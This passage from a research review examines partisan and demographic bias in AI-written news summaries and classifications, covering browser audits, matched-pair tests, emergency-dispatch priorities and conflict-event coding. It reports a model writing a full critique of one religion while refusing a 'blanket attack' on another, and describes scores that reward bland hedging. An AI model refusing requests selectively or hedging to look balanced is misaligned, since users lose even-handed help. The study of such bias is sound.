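The gap between the two Republican rows shrinks from 19 points to 9. Most of the remaining gap comes from Edge, and Comet has none. The change makes sense because only 835 articles were labelled pro-Republican, compared with 4,203 labelled anti-Republican, and a larger share of labels will be wrong in a rare category. But the Democratic rows, which looked equal before, now differ. Overall, the summaries lost more of the content that helps Republicans than of the content that helps Democrats. The explanation about side themes may account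 for some of this, but it would have to explain more than Xia and colleagues claimed it did.

Regression to the mean could also explain another of their findings. Right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets got more neutral summaries 62 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for right-leaning articles in centrist outlets. Neutral articles tended to drift towards the leaning of their outlet. The researchers suggest that the browsers may take the outlet into account, or that the articles really differ. But a "right-leaning" label is more likely to be a mistake on an article from a left-leaning outlet than on one from a centrist outlet, and a second score would tend to correct it.

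### Shorter texts

The test with totals assumes that the classifier errs equally often on articles and summaries, which may not be true. A summary gives the classifier less text to judge, and it may label a text neutral simply because it found no evidence of slant. A long article is also more likely to contain an angry passage, so even cutting sentences at random would remove some anger.

In the audit, article length seems to matter more for some measures than for others. When an article was one standard deviation longer, the odds that its summary reduced anger were about 1.6 times as high. The odds of a reduction were also higher for fear and for stance towards both parties. Length had no significant effect for ideology or general negativity. Some of the fall in anger is therefore probably a result of compression, which any short summary would produce, but the fall in ideological slant is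 harder to explain that way.

The cause matters for deciding whether the model has a tendency of its own, although the reader gets a less angry summary either way. Human-written summaries of the same length would help to identify the cause, but Xia and colleagues compared the model's summaries only with the full articles. Pastorino and Moosavi's jury study, described in the previous section, did include human summaries, and most of the larger models framed more often than the humans did. The two results are compatible, because a model's summary can have less slant than the full article and still have more than a BBC journalist's one-sentence summary.

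### Studies that found slant added or altered

Other studies have reached less reassuring conclusions, mostly by using a different baseline or a different way of counting. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged over all the models tested, and calls this framing bias. Like the browser audit, it compares summaries with the source text. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. GPT-4o-mini labels the source and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's.

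That score counts both toning down and adding emotion as changes. In the earlier version, GPT-3.5-turbo changed the label of 24.8 percent of 1,000 news interviews. About 13 percent of the interviews moved towards neutral and 11.5 percent moved away from it, while almost none switched between positive and negative.

When scored this way, the browser audit shows sentiment changing at a surprisingly similar rate, with about 22 percent of its summaries having a different negativity label from their article. The direction of the changes differs, however. About four in five of the browsers' changes were towards neutral, compared with just over half of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Newer models might explain this difference, or interviews might be harder to condense without sharpening their tone. The studies also used different classifiers, so the comparison is only approximate.

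Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, found a pro-Democratic lean in summaries of 20,344 articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They did not score the articles at all. Instead, they had four models write three summaries of each article: one neutral, one aligned with Democratic views and one aligned with Republican views. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set:

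P = (performance at telling Democratic from neutral) − (performance at telling Republican from neutral)

If the classifier scored 80 percent on the first task and 85 percent on the second, P would be −5 points, meaning that the neutral summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic ones. P was negative on average for every issue, and the most extreme value was −9.49, on guns. P is the difference between two classifier scores, not the percentage of summaries that were slanted.

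In one example, about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico, the default summary included a call for stricter gun laws in nearly the same words as the Democratic version, which is hard to defend as neutral. But the average result has other possible causes. If a model exaggerates more when it writes as a Republican, its Republican summaries will be easier to spot, and P will be negative even if the neutral summaries are fair. P could also be negative if the articles leaned left and the model summarised them faithfully. The models were LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2, all from 2023, so the size of the lean is weak evidence about current systems.

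Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, took 1,018 political events that left, centre and right outlets had all reported, and asked four models for a neutral summary of each centre report. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measured whether each summary was closer to the left or the right article.

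For all four models, most summaries were about equally close to both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned slightly further right than the others, but it differed from GPT-4o-mini by only 0.005 on a similarity scale whose maximum is 1. The comparison may miss a good deal of slant, because an embedding also reflects a text's topic and facts. Replacing "bumped into" with "knocked to the ground" might barely change the score for a whole article. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how similar the centre reports were to each side, so their result doesn't show how much the summaries' slant differed from that of the original reports.

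One model could produce all of these results. Suppose it tones down a third of slanted articles, whichever way they lean, and the articles it receives about guns mostly lean left. Its summaries would be less slanted than their sources overall, and someone counting changed labels would still find many. Two thirds of the slanted articles would keep their slant, so its summaries on guns would resemble its Democratic versions more than its Republican ones. A centrist report would give it little slant to pass on, so its summary would be about equally close to the left and right coverage.

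For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries used their own knowledge of the news to assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of responses, sourcing problems in 31 percent, and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. The EBU also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the first two figures in July 2026.

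None of these figures measures how often an assistant editorialises, that is, adds a judgement or an angle of its own. An answer can cite the wrong source or an outdated fact without favouring anybody. The assistants' task also differed from the browsers', because an assistant answering a question about the news has to choose its sources and may have to combine conflicting ones, whereas the browsers only had to condense a given page.

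### Is toning down neutral?

In the browser audit, Xia and colleagues treat less slant and less anger as improvements, although they acknowledge that readers can learn from tone how urgent or important an event is. Some of what summaries remove is also condemnation, and removing it makes them more favourable to whoever was condemned. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, give the example of a 2002 news article that quoted campaign groups' fierce criticism of an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be an accurate summary, but readers would not learn how strongly the groups had condemned it.

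To measure this loss, they had Llama-3-70B summarise 60 news articles using five different prompts. Eight media and communication experts rated, from 1 to 5, how well the summaries of 24 of these articles preserved the original moral framing. Summaries from a plain request averaged 2.83, while those from the other prompts averaged between 3.46 and 3.96. When the experts explained how the summaries differed, 58 percent of their comments about the plain ones concerned lost moral framing.

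The largest loss was in quotations. The articles contained 4.3 quotations on average, 2.3 of which included a morally charged word. The plain summaries contained 1.2, of which 0.4 included one. Any summary must leave out some quotations, but these left out morally charged ones at a higher rate, keeping only 16 percent of them compared with about 27 percent of all quotations. The audit's ideology score would probably not reflect this loss, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that the writer only quotes.

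Asking the model to preserve the moral framing helped, but it also led the model to add moral language to neutral passages. Such additions accounted for 14 percent of the experts' comments when the prompt simply asked, and 23 percent when it had the model list the morally charged words first. The best results came from giving the model a list of words chosen by a classifier trained on human labels, which cut the figure to 2 percent. Models seem able to preserve an article's moral judgements, but they need help recognising them.

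When an event is ambiguous, removing a condemnation can be a charitable reading. Suppose an article about the march quotes a bystander who called the collision "a cowardly, deliberate shove", and the summary says "a bystander criticised the officer's conduct". The calmer wording would probably score as less angry and less negative, but it also favours the officer, because it replaces the only allegation of intent with a general complaint.

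The same edit would improve a summary of a different article. If the reporter had written "a cowardly, deliberate shove" based only on the silent video, the phrase would go beyond the evidence, and dropping it would bring the summary closer to the open reading. Both edits could lower a slant score by the same amount. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check who made the judgement and what the record supports, as well as how the article sounds.

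## Does the reading change when only the actor changes?

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be part of a double standard. Suppose the same collision happens at two marches, one for abortion rights and one against, and the records are identical apart from the marchers' cause. A model writes "An officer bumped into a protester, who fell" about the first march and "An officer knocked a protester to the ground" about the second. Each sentence fits its record, so an editor who saw only one would have no reason to object. But the officer gets the benefit of the doubt only in the first summary.

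Researchers test for this with *matched pairs*, two inputs that differ in only one feature, such as who the actor is. The method suits ambiguous events because a scorer doesn't need to know whether an officer shoved a protester, only whether the model treats that question the same way in both cases. However, a model that makes the same mistake about every actor would still pass.

One summary of each version isn't enough, since two summaries of the same record would probably differ too. Suppose a model excuses the officer in 70 of 100 summaries of the first march and 55 of 100 summaries of the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

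√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.068

That gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points. With the same shares but only 20 summaries of each version, the interval would run from about −15 to 45, so the double standard could easily be due to chance. More summaries improve the estimate only for this one incident, so a study also needs many different pairs.

### Which attacks people call terrorism

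Real news coverage rarely includes pairs of events that differ only in the actor. De Coster, Veilleux-Lepage and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Bias and Prejudice in Reporting*, analysed 10,233 articles from six British and American newspapers and found more negative emotional language about attacks by Muslims than about other attacks. But real attacks also differ in weapon, target and death toll, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the perpetrator's religion.

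Huff and Kertzer (2018), in *How the Public Defines Terrorism*, avoided this problem by inventing the attacks. They showed 1,400 American adults short summaries of violent incidents and asked whether each one was terrorism. They randomized the details of each incident, including the weapon, the target, the number of casualties, the motive and whether the summary identified the perpetrator as Muslim. With enough random incidents, the Muslim perpetrators have much the same mix of weapons and motives as the others, so a difference in how people label their attacks must come from the religion.

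Tactics mattered a great deal. People were more likely to call a bombing with no casualties terrorism than a shooting that killed two. Motive mattered too. People were most likely to use the label when the attacker had political goals and least likely when the violence came from a personal dispute. In a shorter account, *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, Huff and Kertzer used the results to predict how the public would label an attack like the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas if the gunman were described in four different ways.

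| Description of the gunman | Predicted chance that people call it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Policy goals | 66% |
| Policy goals, and Muslim | 73% |

Only the last step, a difference of 7 points, changes the actor alone. The larger step, from 48 to 66 percent, changes the stated motive. People have good reason to respond to that, because a political aim is a large part of what "terrorism" means.

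The Monkey Cage's *Should Robert Bowers, the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting suspect, be called a terrorist?* (2018) describes another experiment, which varied the suspect's ethnicity and group membership separately. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to call an Arab suspect a terrorist than a suspect of unstated ethnicity, but about equally likely to call a white suspect one. When the suspect belonged to an extremist group, 58 percent called the Islamist a terrorist and 9.5 percent called the white supremacist one. Including a suspect of unstated ethnicity was useful because a gap between the Arab and white suspects alone would not have shown whether people were being harsh to one or lenient to the other.

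The same design works with longer texts. In *The role of labelling bias in the portrayals of acts of 'terrorism'*, West and Lloyd took a real news article about a Muslim perpetrator and wrote a modified version for comparison. A news article is closer than a list of attributes to what a summariser receives.

Huff later put the terrorism question to language models with Caleb Lucas, in *The misclassification of terrorism in large language models* (2025). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a May 2026 paper by Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues, reports that Huff and Lucas found the perpetrator's identity affects whether models call an invented incident terrorism. The models used the label more readily for Muslims than for Christians, and more readily for right-wing perpetrators than for left-wing ones. Phan and colleagues don't give the size of these differences,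 so they can't be compared with the 7 points for humans. In their own test, Phan and colleagues treat Islam as the left-wing counterpart of Christianity. On that coding, the models were harsher on the left when religion varied and harsher on the right when politics varied, so a single political lean would not explain both results.

Swapping the actor can also change the kind of act a model describes. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) examined how models continued prompts about characters of different religions. Armed robbery and domestic violence appeared more or less regardless of religion, but bombs and terrorism appeared only for Muslims, a difference that would be lost if we only counted violent completions.

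### Eleven models and the emergency line

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, wrote 15 invented calls to the American emergency number, each in two versions. Five pairs varied religious appearance, with only one version mentioning a Muslim name or an item such as a turban or hijab. In another five, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. The last five changed someone's gender. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, assigned each call a priority level from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for 19,800 answers in all.

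The measure is simple:

shift = average priority with the cue − average priority without it

A shift of +0.1 could mean that 10 calls in 100 moved up one level. For the gender pairs, the shift is the female version's score minus the male version's.

In six of the calls, violence was clearly under way, as with a stabbing in a park or a man punching a passenger on a platform. The cue made almost no difference in these calls, where the average absolute shift was 0.015. In the other nine, the right level was unclear, and the average was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine calls. The same models would have looked nearly unbiased on a test made up mostly of clear cases.

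Four of the ambiguous calls show why direction matters as well as size. The figures are averages over all eleven models.

| Call | Cue | Shift in English | Shift in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station and walks away | Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes | Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| A drunk man harasses passers-by outside a bar | Black | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |
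| A man follows the caller home at night | Black | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |

Changing the suspect's race shifted the call's priority in opposite directions in the two scenarios. In the scenario outside the bar, five of the eleven models gave the English call a higher priority when the suspect was Black, and none gave it a lower one. When the caller reported being followed home, seven models gave the English call a lower priority for a Black suspect, and DeepSeek's average fell by more than a full level. If the models were only repeating a stereotype of Black men as dangerous, both shifts should be positive. The average of the two English shifts is −0.05, which looks like nearly equal treatment even though the models treated the suspect differently in both calls.

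Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have over-corrected when they trained models not to associate Black men with crime, but their data can't confirm this. Assigning the call a lower priority gives the man the benefit of the doubt, but it also leaves a frightened caller waiting longer.

A few models can also dominate an average. On the Mandarin version of the monument call, Claude's priority fell by 2 levels and DeepSeek's by 1.53 when the man appeared Muslim. The average change across all eleven models was −0.261, but without those two it was about +0.07, so it would be misleading to describe most of the models as lenient to Muslims near monuments.

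The 30 repetitions are closer to ten independent answers than thirty, because the researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases, using ten combinations three times each. The significance levels are therefore probably overstated. The race pairs also compare "a Black man" with no description, so part of the shift could come from the caller giving any physical description. A version with "a white man" would help to check this.

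For this report's question, the main limitation is that the output is a priority level. That level reflects how urgent a call seems, which depends on both what the model assumes about the suspect and how it weighs the caller's safety. Guey and colleagues also don't try to determine which level was correct. Still, their results suggest looking for uncharitable summaries in records that can be read in more than one way.

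### Seven ways to slant a text

Phan and colleagues use matched pairs to test free text for *covert political bias*, in which a model never states a political opinion but treats the two sides differently in its wording, emphasis or willingness to help. Their checklist contains 38 techniques in seven categories. The examples below are invented, and each assumes that the model uses the technique for one march but not the other.

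| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information Selection | 5 | Mentioning the protester's old arrest but not the complaints against the officer |
| Framing and Emphasis | 8 | Opening with the traffic danger and leaving the fall until the end |
| Linguistic Manipulation | 8 | Writing that police "reported" but marchers "alleged" |
| Agency and Causality | 7 | "A protester was hurt" instead of "an officer hurt a protester" |
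| Sourcing and Authority | 5 | Quoting only witnesses who support the officer |
| Rhetorical Deflection | 3 | Answering a complaint about the officer with one about other marchers |
| Epistemic Double Standards | 2 | Demanding proof of the protester's account and accepting the officer's |

The Agency and Causality category matters most for blame. It includes two constructions from the second section, the agentless passive ("Mistakes were made") and nominalization ("The destruction occurred"). Its other techniques need no unusual grammar. A writer can blame an opponent's failure on character and an ally's on circumstances. Putting "but" between two facts plays down the first, so "the officer apologised, but the protester was hurt" plays down the apology, and reversing the order plays down the injury. A writer can also place two events side by side and let the reader infer that one caused the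 other, as in "The chanting grew louder and an officer moved in."

The paper's main example combines several of these. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, received the same request to criticise Christianity and to criticise Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity that attributed colonialism, persecution and shame to the religion, its authorities and its teachings. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique that attributed harm to extremist movements, some countries' laws and patriarchal interpretations. Either approach would be reasonable, but using one for Christianity and the other for Islam is a problem.

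### Two scores and how to cheat on them

The test set has 50 pairs of topics or people, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the researchers ask the model to support four claims about each side (that it is good, bad, right or wrong), using five wordings, such as "Argue that" and "Tell me evidence that supports". This produces 1,000 matched pairs of requests. A second model then judges the answers in two ways.

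- *Sentiment Consistency*: the judge reads both answers of a pair together, checks them against the 38 techniques, and decides whether the difference in treatment shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Despite the name, this score covers framing as well as emotional tone.
- *Helpfulness Consistency*: the judge reads each answer separately and decides whether it is helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful.

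Each score is the average of these grades as a percentage, and higher is better. A model can do well on either score without being fair. If it hedges and moralises about everything, it gets a high Sentiment score because its paired answers match, but those answers are of little use. If it argues wholeheartedly for whatever case the user requests, it will be helpful every time, but it may argue much more forcefully for one side than for the other.

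A summariser could easily use the first trick. The sentence "An incident occurred involving an officer and a protester" treats every officer and every protester alike, but it omits the fall.

Raising one of the two scores can lower the other. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's instructions to Claude on even-handedness, its Sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its Helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, leaving the average of the two almost unchanged.

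The Helpfulness score also has a weakness, because it averages individual answers instead of comparing them. Suppose the three grades are worth 0, 50 and 100 percent. A model that fully helps with an attack on Christianity and refuses one on Islam would average 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helps with both. Although its name includes "consistency", the score can't distinguish a double standard from equally partial help. Detecting that difference is left to the Sentiment judge.

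| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

None of the commercial models reached 50 percent on Sentiment Consistency. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the ranking is out of date. More importantly for summaries, every prompt in this test asks for praise, criticism, evidence or an argument. A model that argues more strongly against one side may still summarise a collision at that side's march fairly, because arguing a one-sided case and summarising a record are different tasks.

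### How the training works

Qwen3-14B, the small open model in the first two rows, improved through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earned high rewards. Phan and colleagues used roughly 500 prompts for each of the two goals. On the helpfulness prompts, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and higher scores earn higher rewards.

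The prompts for balance need a definition of the middle. For each topic, the researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one as reference points. A judge then places the model's answer between them, from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the midpoint, and separately rates how helpful it is. The reward is

reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness)

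Multiplication prevents the model from earning a good reward through blandness. Suppose that balance is worth 1 at the midpoint, 0.5 one step away and 0 at either extreme, while helpfulness is worth 1 for a useful answer, 0.2 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken one. (Only the general shape of these values matches the paper.) Then:

- Balanced and useful: 1 × 1 = 1
- Slightly slanted but useful: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
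- Balanced fence-sitting: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- Balanced but broken: 1 × 0 = 0

If the formula added the two parts, the balanced but broken answer would score 1 and the noncommittal one 1.2, so the scoring would do less to encourage substantive answers.

The improvement is large, but some of it probably comes from training for the test. The judge that rewarded Qwen during training used the same list of techniques as the judge that scored it afterwards, while the commercial models had no such training. Phan and colleagues did use a different model, GPT-5.5, as the final judge, and they report that the ranking stayed the same with other judges. Qwen also improved from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts. That is better evidence of a general change, although the test measures willingness to help more than framing.

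The midpoint is harder to defend for ambiguous events. If Gemini's left-leaning answer is mild and its right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint moves to the right, and the trained model learns that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. But even a perfect midpoint between "the officer attacked her" and "she walked into him" might be "he pushed her a little", which nobody alleged and the video doesn't show. An open summary, which describes the cause as unclear, isn't halfway between the two accusations.

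### When the actor's identity is evidence

All of these comparisons assume that the paired cases deserve the same treatment, which is doubtful for some of the 50 pairs. For instance, veganism is paired with the carnivore diet, and one prompt is a request for evidence that each is good. If one diet has more evidence behind it, honest answers should express more confidence in that diet, and a perfectly symmetrical pair of answers would mislead. The list of slanting techniques itself includes false balance, the presentation of unequal arguments as equal. Phan and colleagues reply that their training targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. Whether it does so in practice depends on how well the judge can distinguish contested framings from consensus positions.

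Events raise the same difficulty because an actor's history can be evidence of motive. Suppose that among collisions like the one in the silent video, 10 percent are deliberate when the officer has a clean record and 40 percent when he has several upheld complaints for shoving marchers. The video fits a shove and an accident equally well, so it doesn't change these figures. A sensible viewer would think a deliberate collision four times as likely with the second officer. If swapping the two officers' names changes a model's reading, the model may just be using information about their records.

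The difference should shrink as the evidence improves. Suppose a second camera produces footage that is 50 times as likely after a deliberate shove as after an accident. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by 50 raises the 10 percent to about 85 and the 40 percent to about 97, so the gap between the officers falls from 30 points to about 12.

In the emergency-call audit, the shifts were concentrated in ambiguous calls. This doesn't show by itself that the models were unfair, because both prejudice and legitimate use of background information would have the most influence there. Two other features of the audit are stronger evidence of unfairness. Guey and colleagues told the models to classify each call based only on what had happened and whether there was danger, so a shift caused by a turban went against the instructions. A turban is also at best negligible evidence about what is in a backpack.

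Suspecting someone is also different from writing the suspicion into a summary. If an article mentions the upheld complaints, the summary can include them and let readers decide how much they matter. If the article doesn't mention them, a model that writes "knocked" because its training data linked the officer's name to them has relied on evidence that readers can't see or check. So a name swap can reveal a real problem even when the suspicion is reasonable.

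### Choosing a fair swap

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by swapping only features that carry no information about what the actor did or why. In the Monkey Cage experiment, the 18-point effect of the gunman's ethnicity is a clearer sign of a double standard than the effect of his membership of an extremist group, because membership is relevant to his motive and ethnicity is not.

Some swaps change more than the actor. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, give the example of changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group" in conflict reports, which changes who used force and whether they had legal authority to do so.

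For the incident at the march, the marchers' cause is a good feature to swap, as Kahan and colleagues did with their protest video. Someone could still object that one movement's marches turn violent more often. The researcher could answer by adding the same sentence to both versions, such as "Earlier marches by the group passed without incident." Invented names similarly remove differences in personal history, because the model has no record of the people named. But they make the test less realistic, since users mostly ask for summaries about real people and groups, whose histories may well be in the model's training data.

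Results also depend on how the actor's group is indicated. Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) had models choose which missing-person cases a newsroom should cover. The models favoured cases labelled "Black" or "Latino" over those labelled "white" or "Asian", but this preference largely disappeared when only the names suggested race. Names may be weaker signals, or developers may have trained models to be careful around explicit labels. But in the 2022 study of religion, *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, specific names led to more violent completions. A researcher who finds no bias with one kind of cue should try another before concluding that the model treats both groups alike.

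### Testing charity in free text

A direct test would give models short accounts that leave the intent open, change only the actor, and score how charitably the summaries interpret the actor's behaviour. Several experiments have done parts of this. Wu and Shi, whose study of an insurance worker appears in the first section, had a model explain an ambiguous act in its own words, but they varied the act and its background instead of the actor. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) adapted a psychological questionnaire of vignettes and compared models under different demographic personas, but it measured how violently a model responds in a conflict, not how it interprets someone else's behaviour.

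*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, has the most useful scoring rules. A completion counts as violent if it describes the person committing violence or implies this through framing, suggested causes or loaded words. Completions that rely on connotation or leave the perpetrator unclear get a separate label. Human raters agreed well overall (kappa = 0.84), but less on the prompt with the most implicit framing (0.71). Both figures were calculated after the ambiguous completions were merged with the non-violent ones. A study of charitable interpretation couldn't merge them, because a summary that leaves the event open to interpretation is different from one that excuses the actor, so its raters would face a harder task.

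For the march, a researcher could write two versions of the record that differ only in the protest's cause, request 100 plain summaries of each, and rate how much hostility and blame each summary assigns to the officer and to the protester. The researcher would label open summaries separately. Repeating this with several dozen incidents would show whether a gap is general or depends on the story, as the shifts in the two race scenarios did.

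The raters shouldn't know which march a summary describes. If they do, their own sympathies may affect whether "moved a protester aside" sounds gentle or sinister to them, and a model's ratings may be biased in the same way. Replacing any mention of the cause with a neutral phrase such as "the march" before rating would remove the most obvious clue.

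## When models misread an act, do they excuse it or condemn it?

Matched pairs can reveal a double standard, but they can't show which of two readings is correct. For that, researchers need a *reference label*, a classification of the event by trained human coders. With reference labels for many events, they can count how often a model mistakes a shove for an accident and how often it makes the opposite error.

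### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose footage from a second camera confirms that, of 100 collisions between officers and protesters, half were shoves and half were accidents. Two models classify the collisions from the original silent videos.

| | Shoves called shoves | Accidents called shoves | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% |
| Model B | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% |

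The models are equally accurate, but three quarters of A's errors condemn an innocent officer and three quarters of B's excuse a guilty one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two aspects of performance. It places each event on a line according to how much the evidence looks like a shove, and assumes that the judge answers "shove" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how far apart the shoves and the accidents lie on that line. The *criterion* (c) is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

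d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here a hit means that the model calls a shove a shove, and a false alarm means that it calls an accident a shove. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. Both models have a sensitivity of about 1.8. Model A's criterion is −0.38, which means it condemns readily, and model B's is +0.38.

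Real models can differ in the same way. On a test of when an AI agent should use a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that two small models had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

The right criterion isn't always zero, because it depends on how common each kind of act is. If nine collisions in ten were accidents, a sensible judge would want stronger evidence before calling one a shove. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models adjust this way when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. When given a base rate, models not yet trained as assistants adjusted too little, and most of the trained ones adjusted too much.

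### Battles and attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi counted errors in both directions for reports of armed conflict. Their reference labels come from ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, whose researchers classify reports of political violence and protest worldwide. ACLED's codebook defines a battle as a violent interaction between two organised armed groups. A short ACLED guide (2023) describes violence against civilians as deliberate harm by an organised armed group to unarmed non-combatants. The distinction matters morally and legally because international humanitarian law permits attacks on fighters but not on civilians.

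The study used 1,000 short event descriptions from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half of them about state forces and half about other armed groups. Four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) sorted each event into one of six categories. So did two models that Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned on 81,104 African events from the same database, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA. Two kinds of error matter most here:

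- *False illegitimation*: the model labels a battle as violence against civilians, which condemns fighting that the coders regarded as combat.
- *False legitimation*: the model labels violence against civilians as a battle, which excuses it.

Each error rate is the share of events of one type that the model labelled as the other. In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians (18.29 percent) and none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a lean of 18.29 percentage points towards condemnation.

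| Model, in Cameroon | Battles read as attacks (of 339) | Attacks read as battles (of 362) | Lean towards condemnation | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 | 0 | +18.29 | 3.9 | −1.05 |
| Llama | 35 | 0 | +10.32 | 4.3 | −0.87 |
| Mistral | 16 | 6 | +3.06 | 3.8 | −0.22 |
| OLMo | 14 | 6 | +2.47 | 3.8 | −0.19 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 | 1 | +0.31 | 5.1 | −0.10 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 | 3 | −0.54 | 5.0 | +0.14 |

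The last two columns apply the formulas above to Muki and Owolabi's counts; Muki and Owolabi don't report these values themselves. An error rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so the calculation adds half an error to each count, a standard correction that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses. The results are rough and probably make the models look better than they are, because they count only confusions between these two categories. Gemma put 38 percent of all the Cameroon events in the wrong category.

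Even so, the last two columns show that Gemma and Mistral were about equally good at telling battles from attacks on civilians, but Gemma was much more likely to condemn. AfroConfliBERT confused the two only three times in 701 events. That mostly explains its small lean, and three errors are too few to establish which way it would lean in uncertain cases.

The leans were smaller in Nigeria, at 11.25 points for Gemma and 6.11 for Llama. Mistral and OLMo had no significant lean there.

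The leans also changed with the prompt. When Muki and Owolabi added three worked examples per category, Gemma's lean in Cameroon fell to 4.0 points, but with five examples it rose to 8.1. Llama's almost disappeared with five examples, while Mistral's and OLMo's rose above 10. Other studies have found similar shifts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that instructions mostly moved the criterion for refusing a request. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed both sensitivity and criterion. A lean therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, so "Gemma condemns" is too general a conclusion.

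### Did Gemma understand the labels?

The prompt without examples listed the six categories but did not define them, so it left out the rule in ACLED's codebook that an ambush of on-duty soldiers counts as a battle even if only one side fired. Gemma labelled a militia's attack on a Nigerian security base, which killed 12 security personnel, as violence against civilians. The other five models labelled it a battle.

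Gemma also applied the label "violence against civilians" to a curfew that a state government imposed after some violence, and to the arrest of a militia leader in which police recovered 48 rifles. Neither report describes an attack on anybody. Gemma may have used the label for almost anything connected with violence, in which case its lean reflects word use more than a bias against the people involved. The improvement with three examples fits this explanation, but the partial reversal with five doesn't. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that in political event coding, even a highly accurate model may not be a faithful coder.

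A lean towards condemnation also doesn't show which side gets condemned. Gemma made the militia look worse when it mislabelled the attack on the security base, but it made Nigerian troops look worse when it gave the same label to their ambush of a militia.

### State and non-state actors

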